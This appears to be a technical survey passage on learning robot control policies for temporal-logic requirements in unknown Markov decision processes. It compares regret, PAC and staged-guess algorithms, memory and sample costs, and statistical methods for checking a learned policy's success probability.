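For the short/long example, with 12 states and $p_{\min}=0.1$, it gives about $9\times10^{13}$ steps at $\varepsilon=0.05$ instead of 11. A rough estimate of $T$ from knowledge of the task is therefore much more useful than an exact value of $p_{\min}$.

Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) base a PAC guarantee for reachability on the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps to the goal among runs that reach it. This distance is 10 for "long". Unlike the recurrence time, it excludes the steps taken in failed runs.

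### Regret during learning

A PAC guarantee mainly concerns the policy at the end. If the robot does useful work while it learns, the policies on the way matter too. Majumdar and colleagues measure them by their regret. If $v^*$ is the best satisfaction probability and $v_k$ that of the policy in episode $k$, the regret after $K$ episodes is

$$R(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(v^*-v_k).$$

An algorithm is regret-free if the average regret $R(K)/K$ tends to 0. If someone picks one of the $K$ policies at random, its expected distance from the best is $R(K)/K$.

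The core of the algorithm handles requirements to reach a goal while avoiding bad states. Before each episode, it collects all the transition probabilities compatible with the data so far and computes the best policy for the most favourable of them. The robot follows this policy until it reaches the goal or a deadline passes, and restarts whenever it enters a bad state. Without a deadline, a policy that never reaches the goal could keep the learner in one episode forever. The deadline in episode $k$ is long enough that, in the favourable model, the robot would miss it with probability at most about $1/\sqrt k$. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the regret over $K$ episodes grows no faster than $\sqrt K$, apart from logarithmic factors.

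For other LTL formulas, the algorithm first learns the graph, using a known lower bound on $p_{\min}$, and then treats accepting end components as the goal and all other end components as bad. Majumdar and colleagues describe learning the graph as polynomial, but the bound contains the factor $1/p_{\min}^{2|S|}$, which is $10^{24}$ in the short/long example.

The published test for accepting end components also rejects some that are accepting. It checks only maximal end components and discards any that contains a state from any $F_i$. Suppose a robot can cross between rooms A and B or rest in A, and must eventually stay in A forever. The two rooms form a maximal end component, which contains a state from $F_i$ in which the robot is outside A. The test therefore rejects the whole component, although the robot could meet the requirement by resting in A. Deleting the states of $F_i$ first, as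 in the procedure above, avoids this error.

The regret bound is weak for realistic numbers of episodes. Average regret can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until it falls below 1. It depends on the longest deadline so far. In the short/long example with $\delta=0.05$ and a longest deadline of 50 steps, its largest term alone exceeds 1 for about 200 million episodes. With the worst-case deadline that the paper derives from $p_{\min}$, that term exceeds 1 for about $6\times10^{22}$ episodes. In practice, the algorithm does much better than the bound guarantees. Majumdar and colleagues report that it converged in fewer episodes than ω-PAC on reach-avoid tasks in a grid world.

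Palasamudram and colleagues criticise the guarantee itself, because a regret-free learner may return to bad policies infinitely often. For example, it could use a useless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After a million episodes it would have done so 1,000 times, so its average regret would be at most 0.001 and would tend to 0, even though the learner would never stop making the mistake. The objection is fair if the aim is to find one policy and keep it. If every episode counts equally, regret is a sensible measure, because rare failures do little harm.

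### Guessing the smallest probability in stages

Palasamudram and colleagues want a learner that needs no prior knowledge and eventually produces only optimal policies. In each stage $k$, their algorithm assumes that $p_{\min}$ is at least $1/2^k$ and tries to keep both the error and the failure probability to at most $1/2^k$. It runs the system, merges the end components it has found, applies bounded value iteration and outputs a policy. It keeps the counts for the next stage but resets the value bounds, so that earlier mistakes do not spread.

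The early stages may assume too large a $p_{\min}$ and return a suboptimal policy. In the short/long example, $p_{\min}$ is 0.1, so stage 4 is the first to assume a small enough value, 1/16. From then on, each stage has a PAC guarantee, and the permitted error is below 0.3, the gap between "long" and "short", so any policy within that error is optimal. The failure probabilities from stage 4 on add up to 1/8, so with probability at least 7/8, every policy from those stages is optimal.

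In general, the failure probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail and every policy after some stage is optimal. Le and colleagues' translation to average rewards guarantees only that the satisfaction probabilities approach the best value.

The learner cannot tell when it has reached that stage, because it depends on $p_{\min}$ and on the gap between the best policy and the next best. A narrow interval between the bounds is no proof either, since it may rest on a wrong guess for $p_{\min}$. Palasamudram and colleagues do derive a lower bound on the gap,

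$$(2D)^{-2|A||S|}\;2^{-2|S|},$$

where $D$ is the largest common denominator needed to write the transition probabilities of any one action as fractions. In the short/long example $D=10$, and the bound is about $2\times10^{-70}$, while the true gap is 0.3. Someone who relied on it would have to wait for stage 232 instead of stage 4.

The number of runs per stage has the same problem. The proof assumes that the rarest transition may require a lucky step in every state, so that a run contains it with probability only

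$$\left(\frac{\mu\,p_k}{|A|}\right)^{|S|},$$

where $\mu$ is the share of random actions and $p_k=1/2^k$. Even with the true value 0.1 in place of $p_k$ and $\mu=0.1$, this is about $2\times10^{-28}$ in the short/long example. In fact, a run takes "long" and ends in the trap with probability at least 0.005. Palasamudram and colleagues admit that the theoretical number of runs is "astronomically large and cannot be used". Their program uses a number that grows with the square of $k$ and in proportion to the number of states found so far. It also ends a run when no new state has appeared for a long time, and takes extra samples where it needs them to confirm an end component.

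They tested this program on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each. The table shows five of them.

| Benchmark | States | States visited | Best probability | Learned policy | Stage | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 7 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
| Dining philosophers | 956 | 46% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 3.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
| Pacman | 498 | 47% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
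| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 93% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 |

The last two columns show when the learned policy's success rate stopped changing. The median over all nine benchmarks was stage 2. The Rabin 3 result is the most encouraging, because the learner found an optimal policy after visiting only one state in 25. A model-based learner therefore does not have to explore the whole system.

The policy became good long before the interval narrowed. For the dining philosophers, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the bounds began to close only around stage 16. A user who waits for a narrow interval will therefore collect many samples after the policy has stopped improving, but the user needs either a narrow interval or a separate test to know that the policy is good.

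Only two of the benchmarks, Pacman and CSMA, test whether the learner can find the best compromise when every policy sometimes fails. The other seven are easier because the best probability of satisfying the requirement is 1 in six of them and 0 in Zeroconf, where every policy is therefore optimal. The program used far fewer runs than the theorem specifies, so the experiments support the general approach but do not confirm the theorem.

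### Continuous systems

A drone's position and speed are continuous, so it never visits exactly the same state twice, and there are no repeated transitions to count. A common solution is to divide the state space into cells and treat each cell as one state of a finite MDP. Different points in a cell have slightly different transition probabilities, and sampling adds further error. The finite model, called an interval MDP, therefore gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value.

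Suppose an action leads to the goal with probability between 0.5 and 0.7, to a trap with probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and to another cell with probability between 0.2 and 0.4. From that cell, the chance of success is 0.5. The worst case puts 0.2 on the trap, 0.5 on the goal and 0.3 on the cell, for a success probability of 0.65. The best case puts 0.7 on the goal, 0.1 on the trap and 0.2 on the cell, for a success probability of 0.8. Value iteration can make this calculation at every step. If the ranges contain the true values, the policy with the highest worst case is guaranteed to satisfy the requirement with at least that worst-case probability.

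In *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, Zhang and Soudjani (2025) build such a model from data for PCTL requirements, without assuming a formula for the dynamics or a particular type of noise. They first estimate how sharply the transition probabilities change from one point to the next, which determines how small the cells must be. They then estimate the probability density of the next state by placing a smooth bump, such as a bell curve, on each observed transition and adding up the bumps. From this density they compute the ranges for the interval MDP and then a policy.

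Under suitable assumptions, the error in the estimated transition probabilities shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-1/(3+d)},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $d$ the number of dimensions. Halving the error therefore takes 32 times as much data in two dimensions and 512 times as much in six. In a finite MDP it takes four times as much. Smaller cells also make the model larger, because halving their width multiplies their number by $2^d$.

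The guarantee is asymptotic, not PAC, so it only describes how the error behaves as the data set grows. Earlier methods based on Gaussian processes, a standard technique for learning functions from data, assume that the noise is additive, and some also require it to be bounded. Zhang and Soudjani's method needs neither assumption, so it also covers heavy-tailed noise, which occasionally produces very large disturbances.

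## Comparing the routes by samples, memory, computation and prior knowledge

The published sample bounds are often too high by many orders of magnitude, so we cannot use them to tell which route needs the fewest samples on a real system. Comparing what each route requires and what it provides is more useful.

| Route | What the user must know | What the learner stores | What it guarantees | Requirements covered |
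|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bounds for a PCTL formula | With a time bound, nothing about the transitions; without one, the graph of the MDP or $p_{\min}$ | A count for each observed transition, and bounds for each number of remaining steps | A yes-or-no answer with a chosen risk of error, if the bounds hold at every sample count | PCTL formulas with one probability operator |
| Reward on a product | A discount factor high enough for the unknown MDP | A value for each system state, automaton state and action | The best policy in the limit, with no signal to stop | All of LTL |
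| Reward without an automaton | Units and horizon for robustness scores; for discounted LTL, only the formula | A policy or a table of values, plus the part of the past that the score depends on | PAC for the value of a discounted formula; in general nothing about the satisfaction probability | Signal temporal logic, truncated LTL, discounted LTL |
| Estimated model | The graph, $p_{\min}$ or a bound on the time to settle | A count for each observed transition, and a value for each product state | A policy within ε of the best, or a bound on regret | All of LTL, and PCTL formulas with one probability operator |

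If the horizon is infinite and the requirement is undiscounted, a learner needs prior knowledge of the transitions to guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples known in advance. Perez and colleagues cite an earlier observation that statistical guarantees need such knowledge even for Markov chains, which have no actions to choose. For rewards on a product, the missing knowledge is the discount factor. Majumdar and colleagues object that these methods offer no guarantee after a finite amount of training. The staged algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues needs no prior knowledge, but it also provides no way to tell when to stop.

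The routes also need different kinds of access to the system. Wang and colleagues draw samples from every undecided state in each iteration, which usually requires a simulator. Fu and Topcu's learner follows runs but sometimes restarts in a random state when an action seems to lead only back to the same state. Perez, Majumdar and their colleagues' algorithms only have to return to the initial state. Q-learning can also work with runs from the initial state, as long as they keep reaching every state that matters.

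### Memory

Take a warehouse with 400 states and four actions, where each action has four possible successors, and a formula whose automaton has five states. A model-based learner needs

$$400\cdot4\cdot4=6{,}400$$

counts. Q-learning on the product needs

$$400\cdot5\cdot4=8{,}000$$

values, and each ε-move in the automaton adds another 400, one for every system state. If every state could follow every other, the model would need $400\cdot4\cdot400=640{,}000$ counts, while the Q-table would stay the same size. On this simple count, model-free learning saves memory only if an action has more possible successors than the automaton has states.

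A working program must store more than the 6,400 counts. A sparse table also has to record which successor each count belongs to, which doubles the total to 12,800 numbers. To compute a policy, the program keeps a value and an action for each of the 2,000 product states, which brings the total to 16,800, about twice the size of the Q-table. It doesn't have to store the product's transitions, because it can compute them from the counts and the automaton.

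Q-learning loses its size advantage as the automaton grows, because each further automaton state adds 1,600 entries to the Q-table but only 800 numbers to the model-based program. The two are equal at 16 automaton states. For the baby-monitoring task, whose automaton has 47 states, the totals are 75,200 for Q-learning and 50,400 for the model.

All of these tables fit easily on a laptop. Memory becomes a serious obstacle for a model only if the system is both large and dense. A system with a million states, four actions per state and four successors per action needs 16 million counts, but if every state can follow every other, there are four trillion possible transitions. Even then, a program that stores counts only for observed transitions never has more counts than samples.

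The direct PCTL method keeps the same counts as a model. It also computes a lower and an upper bound for each state, action and number of remaining steps, or 32,000 bounds for a horizon of ten and 3.2 million for 1,000. A program can avoid storing them all by drawing each sample as soon as the backward recursion reaches its step.

A neural network's size does not depend on the number of states. For example, a network has 4,932 parameters if its inputs are the robot's two coordinates and five indicators for the automaton state, and it has two hidden layers of 64 units and one output per action. Dividing the warehouse into 40,000 cells instead of 400 would increase the Q-table to 800,000 entries, but the network could stay the same size. However, many programs that train such networks also keep a buffer of past steps to learn from again. A buffer of 100,000 steps holds at least 400,000 numbers,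 so it can take up far more memory than the network. The network also lacks the convergence guarantees that tables have.

### Computation

In the warehouse example, an ordinary Q-learning update compares four values and changes one. Shao and Kwiatkowska's counterfactual method does this once for each automaton state. One round of value iteration on the estimated product takes $2{,}000\cdot4\cdot4=32{,}000$ multiplications, or 3.2 million if the transitions are dense.

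This computation is manageable if the learner doesn't recompute its policy too often. Fu and Topcu's algorithm recomputes it at most once per system state, however large the automaton is. For the sparse warehouse, 400 recomputations of 50 rounds each take 640 million multiplications, which a modern computer can do in seconds.

Recomputing after every small batch of samples is much slower. In the bounded-time experiments by Wang and colleagues, an iteration took about 0.12 seconds on the dice model with 121 states and 1.35 seconds on the one with 1,369, so the time grew in proportion to the number of states. Updating the bounds less often would reduce the computation, but the learner would detect a decisive result later.

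How much computation matters depends on how long each sample takes to collect. Shao and Kwiatkowska's fastest method learned the office task in under half a minute of simulation, but a real robot that takes one step per second would need eight days for the same 0.7 million steps. A few extra minutes of planning would be worthwhile there even if they saved only one step in a thousand.

### Samples and the size of the automaton

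A model-based learner can use each observed step for every automaton state, so in the warehouse it has only 1,600 state-action pairs to learn about, while the Q-table has 8,000 entries.

Some model-based algorithms lack this advantage. Fu and Topcu's sample bound depends on the number of system states, not product states, but Perez and colleagues treat the whole product as the unknown MDP. The number of samples they require per state-action pair grows with the square of the number of states. Going from 400 system states to 2,000 product states multiplies the samples per pair by about 25. There are also five times as many pairs, so the total rises by a factor of about 125. Pooling the counts of all product pairs that share a system state and action should remove this factor, because the automaton adds no uncertainty.

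A model-free learner can get the same advantage through counterfactual updates. One real step in the warehouse then changes five entries, one for each automaton state. But ordinary Q-learning still needs repeated visits to carry the value of a success back to the start. In the short/long example, it needs at least ten runs of "long" before the estimate at the start changes. A model-based learner needs only one successful run, because value iteration on the stored counts carries the value back through the whole chain.

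Storing runs and replaying them in reverse, as Chang and Bansal do, also closes most of this gap. A Q-learner that replays its data for every automaton state can therefore need nearly as few samples as a model-based learner, but it needs memory to store the runs, which contain the same information as transition counts.

### When directed sampling pays

The number of samples a learner saves by concentrating on promising actions depends on how much the actions differ. Suppose four actions are available for one step, the threshold is 0.8, and the learner has to show that none of them reaches it. We use Hoeffding's simple margin with $\delta=0.05$ and assume the sample means equal the true values, as in the earlier example with 185 and 12 tries.

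If one of four actions succeeds with probability 0.6 and the other three with 0.2, the directed learner needs 47 tries of the better action and six of each of the others, or 65 in total. Trying all four equally often would take 188 tries. If all four succeed with probability 0.6, the directed learner also needs 188, because it has to rule out each action separately.

If all actions are equally good, every policy is optimal, so a learner can choose one at random without taking any samples. It needs many samples only if it must prove that its choice is optimal.

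In a larger system, most of the saving comes from states that the learner can ignore. If 1,000 samples per pair are enough, covering the whole warehouse takes 1.6 million samples. If only a tenth of the pairs matter for the formula, a learner that samples only those pairs needs 160,000. A model-based learner can also save samples this way. For example, the algorithm of Perez and colleagues can stop without exploring the states that its final policy does not reach.

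### One model for several formulas

A Q-table contains values for one formula, so a new formula usually requires training a new table. The designer can reuse transition counts for any formula whose propositions depend only on the system's state, by relabeling the states if necessary, building the new product and computing a policy. Majumdar and colleagues similarly note that a learner has to identify the graph only once for a fixed system and can then use it for any LTL formula.

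A shared model also provides one guarantee for all the formulas. If the margins for all transitions hold together with probability 0.95, the bounds computed from them for twenty formulas are all correct with at least that probability. If twenty independent tests each had an error probability of 0.05, the chance of at least one wrong answer would be about 64%. The designer could keep that chance below 5% by reducing each test's error probability to 0.0025. For a one-step test with Hoeffding's margin, this takes about 80% more samples per formula.

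The accuracy for a new formula can still be worse. In Fu and Topcu's analysis, the error bound grows in proportion to the horizon, so a model guaranteed to keep the error below 0.1 over 50 steps is guaranteed only to keep it below 0.2 over 100 steps. A formula that takes longer to satisfy may therefore need more data, even on the same system.

Directed sampling also limits reuse, because a learner that has explored only the route to the charger has little data about the loading bay. If the robot will still be available later, the designer can keep the counts and sample the missing parts when a new formula needs them. It is safer to cover the whole system from the start if all the data must come from one measurement campaign. With the numbers above, ten formulas that each concern a different tenth of the warehouse require 1.6 million samples either way. If the formulas overlap, a learner that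 keeps its counts needs fewer samples, but one that starts again each time still needs 160,000 per formula.

### Experimental comparisons

In benchmark tests, Chang and Bansal's model-free learner needed far fewer samples than a model-based method, which is evidence against a general rule that models save samples. But the tests covered only plain reachability, which doesn't need an automaton, so they don't measure the advantage that a model gains by sharing data among automaton states.

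Shao and Kwiatkowska compared their model-free method with three other model-free methods. In the office task, learning with Hahn and colleagues' reward took the most training steps. The results don't show how many steps a model-based learner would have needed on the same tasks.

Majumdar and colleagues compared their model-based algorithm with the one by Perez and colleagues. A robot had to reach a target in a small grid without touching the surrounding walls. Each move succeeded with probability 0.9 and otherwise left the robot where it was. On the smallest grid, which has five states once the walls are merged into one state, their algorithm converged much faster. They believe this is because it uses its confidence bounds from the first episode, while the other algorithm does not use the observed frequencies of an action until that action has enough samples. Their program received the graph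 as an input, so the experiment did not include learning it.

Comparing numbers across papers is unreliable because the experiments differ. Fu and Topcu's model-based learner found the optimal policy on a 100-cell grid after 155,089 steps, and Shao and Kwiatkowska's learner did so on a 64-cell frozen lake after about 150,000. But the robot moves in the intended direction only a third of the time on the lake, compared with at least three quarters of the time on the grid. The formulas and restart rules also differ.

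The comparison also depends on when a learner counts as finished. On Fu and Topcu's eight-state MDP, with a target error of 0.01, the policy was optimal by step 204,468, but the algorithm continued until step 274,968. At least the last quarter of the samples therefore did not improve the policy. Stopping a Q-learner as soon as its policy is good avoids these extra samples, but only an observer who knows the true MDP can tell when to stop.

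A fair experiment would give both learners the same task, access and prior knowledge. It would measure how many samples each learner needs to find a good policy and how many it needs to prove that the policy is good. Repeating the experiment with automata of different sizes would show how much sharing data among automaton states helps in practice.

### Choosing a route

A designer can decide in the following order:

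1. Check the horizon. If the task has a natural deadline, put it in the formula. For a single PCTL operator with a deadline of a few steps, use direct confidence bounds if a simulator can start in any state and a yes-or-no answer is enough. If the robot can only start in its initial state, or if the deadline is long, estimate the transitions instead, because the separate margins of the direct method add up.
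2. Decide what needs a certificate. Tests on fresh runs can show that one policy meets a time-bounded requirement, whichever route produced it. Showing that no policy can meet the requirement, or that the chosen one is nearly the best, takes upper bounds on all policies. Rewards don't provide these. With an infinite horizon and no discounting, such a certificate also requires a defensible value for $p_{\min}$, the graph together with a horizon, or a bound on the time to settle. If none of these is available, shorten the horizon or do without the certificate.
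3. Count the formulas and price the samples. If there are several formulas, or if each sample takes time on a real robot, estimate a model and keep the counts. For one LTL formula and a fast simulator, Q-learning on the product is simpler. Use two discount factors and counterfactual updates.
4. Compare the number of states with the available memory. A sparse model is practical for millions of states. If the transitions are dense or the state is continuous, use a neural network with a reward on the product, and expect a measured success rate instead of a guarantee. A robustness score can help if the learner would otherwise rarely see a success. For a continuous system with only a few dimensions, a model with ranges of probabilities can still give a guarantee.

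Suppose the warehouse robot must visit its charger at least once in every 50 steps of a 1,000-step shift. The automaton needs about 50 states to track the time since the last visit, and the best action can also depend on how much of the shift is left. A Q-table that includes both would have $400\cdot50\cdot1{,}000\cdot4=80$ million entries. The estimated model still has 6,400 counts, and 1,000 rounds of value iteration take about 320 million multiplications. The finite shift also makes a PAC guarantee possible without knowing $p_{\min}$, so estimating the model is the better choice. A product with a two-state automaton and a Q-table of 3,200 entries would be enough if the robot only had to visit the charger repeatedly, with no deadline, and the designer had a fast simulator and did not need a certificate.

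## Checking the learned policy

Suppose training has produced a policy that chooses "long", and a designer wants to know whether it reaches the goal with probability at least 0.8. The designer cannot tell from the average return during training, which can fall below the true success probability because of discounting or exceed it because of rewards from runs that later fail.

Exploration also distorts the average. Suppose a robot walks 50 steps along a ledge, and at each step it has a 0.1 chance of picking one of four actions at random, one of which takes it over the edge. It completes the walk in only about 28% of training runs ($0.975^{50}$), but without exploration it never falls. The learned Q-values describe the policy without exploration, but the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Shao and Kwiatkowska criticise earlier experiments for judging the settings only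 indirectly, by inspecting the values or comparing rewards.

The designer should therefore switch off exploration and learning, and then measure how often the resulting policy satisfies the formula.

### Exact checking with a known model

Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. If the policy uses an automaton as its memory, each state of the chain is a pair of a system state and an automaton state. A model checker finds the BSCCs of the chain and works out which of them satisfy the formula. The satisfaction probability $x(s)$ is 1 in those BSCCs and 0 in the others. Everywhere else it solves the linear equations

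$$x(s)=\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s,s')\,x(s'),$$

where $P_\pi$ contains the transition probabilities under the policy. For "long" this gives 0.9 at the start.

Shao and Kwiatkowska write this chain in PRISM's input format and use PRISM to compute the probability of the original LTL formula. This probability does not depend on the reward or the discount factors, so it can be used to compare policies from different training methods fairly. It also counts runs that satisfy the formula even if a premature guess has sent the automaton into its trap.

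The accuracy of the answer depends on both the solver and the model. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) note in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that the usual stopping rule for value iteration can give arbitrarily wrong results, so the solver should compute upper and lower bounds or solve the equations directly. If the transition probabilities are estimates, even an exact answer from PRISM applies to the estimated system, not the real one. This check therefore suits benchmark studies, where the true MDP is known.

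### Testing on fresh runs

Without the true model, the designer can run the fixed policy $n$ times from the initial state and count the successes. If a fraction $\hat p$ of independent runs succeed, Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided bound on the true probability $p$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$p\ \ge\ \hat p-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $\delta=0.05$ and $n=150$, the margin is just under 0.1. If 135 of the 150 runs succeed, $\hat p$ is 0.9 and the lower bound is just above 0.8, so the policy passes. The earlier figure of 185 runs was for a two-sided interval, but only the lower bound matters here.

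A policy with a true success probability of 0.9 will often fail this test because its success rate in the sample is slightly lower. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of successes. Its one-sided 95% lower bound is the success probability that would give a 5% chance of seeing at least as many successes as were observed.

The designer can also use the sequential probability ratio test, which does not fix the number of runs in advance. To compare success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the designer starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by $0.9/0.8$ after each success and by $0.1/0.2$ after each failure, and stops when it reaches 20 or 1/20. If the policy's success probability is 0.8 or less, the score reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. If it is 0.9, the score reaches 1/20 with probability at most 5%. If it is between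 0.8 and 0.9, either result is possible.

| Test of "at least 0.8" | Runs | Successes needed | Chance that a policy with probability 0.9 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 150 | 135 | 57% |
| Hoeffding | 300 | 262 | 94% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 150 | 129 | about 95% |
| Sequential ratio test | about 75 on average | depends on the order of results | at least 95% |

Estimating a probability precisely takes far more runs than comparing it with a distant threshold. To get within 0.01 at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 runs, whatever the true probability. Budde and colleagues calculate that the Clopper–Pearson interval needs at most 9,701 runs, when the probability is 0.5, and roughly 3,600 when it is near 0.9. They suggest using part of the permitted error for a rough estimate first, then calculating the number of further runs from the value in the estimated range that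 requires the most. Their work builds on *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024), whose experiments also favoured Clopper–Pearson over Hoeffding.

Many programs use less reliable intervals. The textbook interval based on the normal distribution has zero width if all runs succeed, so after 20 successes in 20 runs it would put the probability at exactly 1, whereas the one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower bound is 0.86. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of existing tools and found that, of the ten that set the number of runs automatically, only two use a method with a proven guarantee. PRISM's simulator is among the other eight because it uses Student's *t* intervals. A paper that cites PRISM should therefore state whether its results came from the exact solver or the simulator.

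Clopper–Pearson intervals also lose their guarantee if the designer checks the interval after every run and stops when it looks good, for the same reason that the stopping rules do during policy search. The sequential ratio test and confidence sequences remain valid under such checks.

### When no finite run settles the formula

With a time bound, each run has a clear result once the time is up. According to *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024), the standard procedure for an unbounded "eventually" continues each run until it reaches the target or a state from which the target is unreachable, which may never happen. The tool by Budde and colleagues assumes that every bottom strongly connected component (BSCC) relevant to reachability has only one state, which is true of most benchmark models. It can therefore end a run at a state that leads only to itself.

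A patrol never ends this way, because no finite run can determine whether $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{charger}$ holds. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, cites an earlier count in which the same was true of 43 of 97 typical software requirements.

Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, solve the problem by detecting when a run has probably entered a BSCC. They pair the Markov chain with a deterministic Rabin automaton and process each run as follows:

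1. Record the visited pairs and the transitions between them as a graph.
2. Find the set of pairs that the run currently keeps revisiting and that has no recorded exit. This set is the candidate.
3. Count how often the run leaves each pair in the candidate, starting when the set becomes the candidate. If the candidate changes, start again.
4. Once every count reaches $k$, end the run and check whether the candidate satisfies the automaton's acceptance condition.

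If the candidate is not a BSCC, at least one of its pairs has an exit, which the run has had at least $k$ chances to take. The probability of missing it every time is at most $(1-p_{\min})^k$, the same bound as for merging end components. For $p_{\min}=0.01$, 299 chances bring the error below 5%. The bound does not depend on the number of pairs in the candidate, because the run has had at least $k$ chances at every pair, including the one with the exit.

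The designer therefore needs a lower bound on $p_{\min}$ to choose $k$, and the bound must hold for the chain that the policy creates. If a randomised policy takes an action with probability 0.1 and this action leads to an exit with probability 0.01, the exit has probability 0.001 per visit. A deterministic policy does not reduce transition probabilities in this way.

A run may pass through many false candidates before it reaches a BSCC, and each could cause an error. Daca and colleagues therefore raise $k$ each time the candidate changes, so that the error probability is at most $\delta/2^i$ for the $i$-th candidate and at most $\delta$ in total. For $p_{\min}=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the first candidate needs 368 chances per pair, and each later one needs about 69 more than the one before.

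Each run can receive the wrong verdict with probability up to $\delta$, so the expected success rate may be up to $\delta$ above or below the true satisfaction probability, and the designer must subtract $\delta$ from the lower bound. With $\delta=0.01$ and a measured success rate of 0.9, this correction raises the number of runs needed for the Hoeffding test against 0.8 from 150 to 185. Plain reachability needs no correction for a lower bound, because the method may miss a success but never records a false one.

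Daca and colleagues tested their method on standard Markov chain benchmarks, where it was fast when the BSCCs were small. It checked an LTL property on a Bluetooth model with more than 569,000 states in 8 seconds, while PRISM's exact solver exceeded the 15-minute limit. But on a queueing model whose only BSCC had more than 501,000 states, their method timed out and the exact solver took 221 seconds.

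Large BSCCs are common in patrol tasks. If a robot patrols a loop of 1,000 steps and the whole loop is the first candidate, giving each pair 368 chances takes 368,000 steps, and 150 such runs take about 55 million. A simulator can run that many steps, but a real robot usually cannot.

If the designer knows the ε-recurrence time $T$ of the chain instead of $p_{\min}$, every run can have length $T$. Perez and colleagues point out that the set of states a run is revisiting after $T$ steps is a true BSCC with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Cutting off the runs therefore adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the sampling error. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and another 0.05 allowed for sampling error, 738 runs give an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability at 95% confidence.

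Fischer's monitor can continue this kind of check after deployment. At each step it judges the run by the set of pairs that the run is revisiting, and it attaches the score

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-p_{\min}}\right)^m,$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of times the run has left any pair in the set. For $p_{\min}=0.01$ and $m=299$, the score is about 20. This is a likelihood ratio. It means that the observed run is at least 20 times as likely under the best-fitting chain as under any chain in which the verdict could be wrong. It is not an error probability of 5% for the whole run, because a run with many false candidates has many opportunities to reach a high score. The score also concerns a single run, so a good score does not show that the policy succeeds with probability 0.8.

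### Mistakes that invalidate a test

**Choosing a checkpoint on its test runs.** Training programs often save the policy at regular intervals, and the designer keeps the checkpoint with the best results. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true probability just below 0.8 of satisfying the formula, and the designer tests each on 50 runs with the Clopper–Pearson bound. Each has a nearly 5% chance of passing, so at least one false pass is likely, as with separate tests for twenty formulas.

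The designer can use these 1,000 runs to choose a checkpoint and then test only that one on 150 new runs. Dividing the permitted error among the checkpoints also works, but Hoeffding's inequality then requires 300 runs per checkpoint, or 6,000 in total, at a sample mean of 0.9. Retraining after a failed test and retesting adds another chance of a false pass. To keep the total error below 5%, the designer can allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and so on.

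Counting unfinished runs as successes, or dropping them, can give a misleading success rate. In dock B, where the robot slips out with probability 0.0001 per step, about 90% of runs of 1,000 steps end with the robot still in the dock. Counting these as successes gives an estimate of 0.9 for "stay forever", but the true probability is 0. If 80 of 100 runs succeed, 5 fail and 15 reach the time limit undecided, dropping the undecided runs gives a success rate of 94%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 80% to 95%. Counting every undecided run as a failure gives a safe lower bound. If most runs are undecided, the designer needs BSCC detection or a requirement with a time bound.

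A controller that uses a policy learned on a product must track the automaton's state when it runs on the real system. Without that state, the robot in the corridor turns the same way every time it reaches the middle. The same failure can occur if the controller restarts during a run and resets the automaton, or if a sensor misses a visit. A test inside the training program would not reveal this, because that program still updates the automaton correctly. The designer should run the complete controller as deployed and check its runs with a separate monitor.

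Running more simulations reduces the sampling error but not the difference between the simulator and the robot. For example, if the simulator leaves out the slip in dock B, a policy that almost surely fails on the real robot passes every simulated test.

A time bound limits how much simulator error can affect the success probability. If the simulator's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, the success probability over ten steps can be wrong by up to about 0.1. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.9 in the simulator may only just reach 0.8 on the robot, which leaves no room for sampling error. For a short task, 150 runs on the real system may be practical, and they test the success probability directly, provided the conditions stay the same from run to run.
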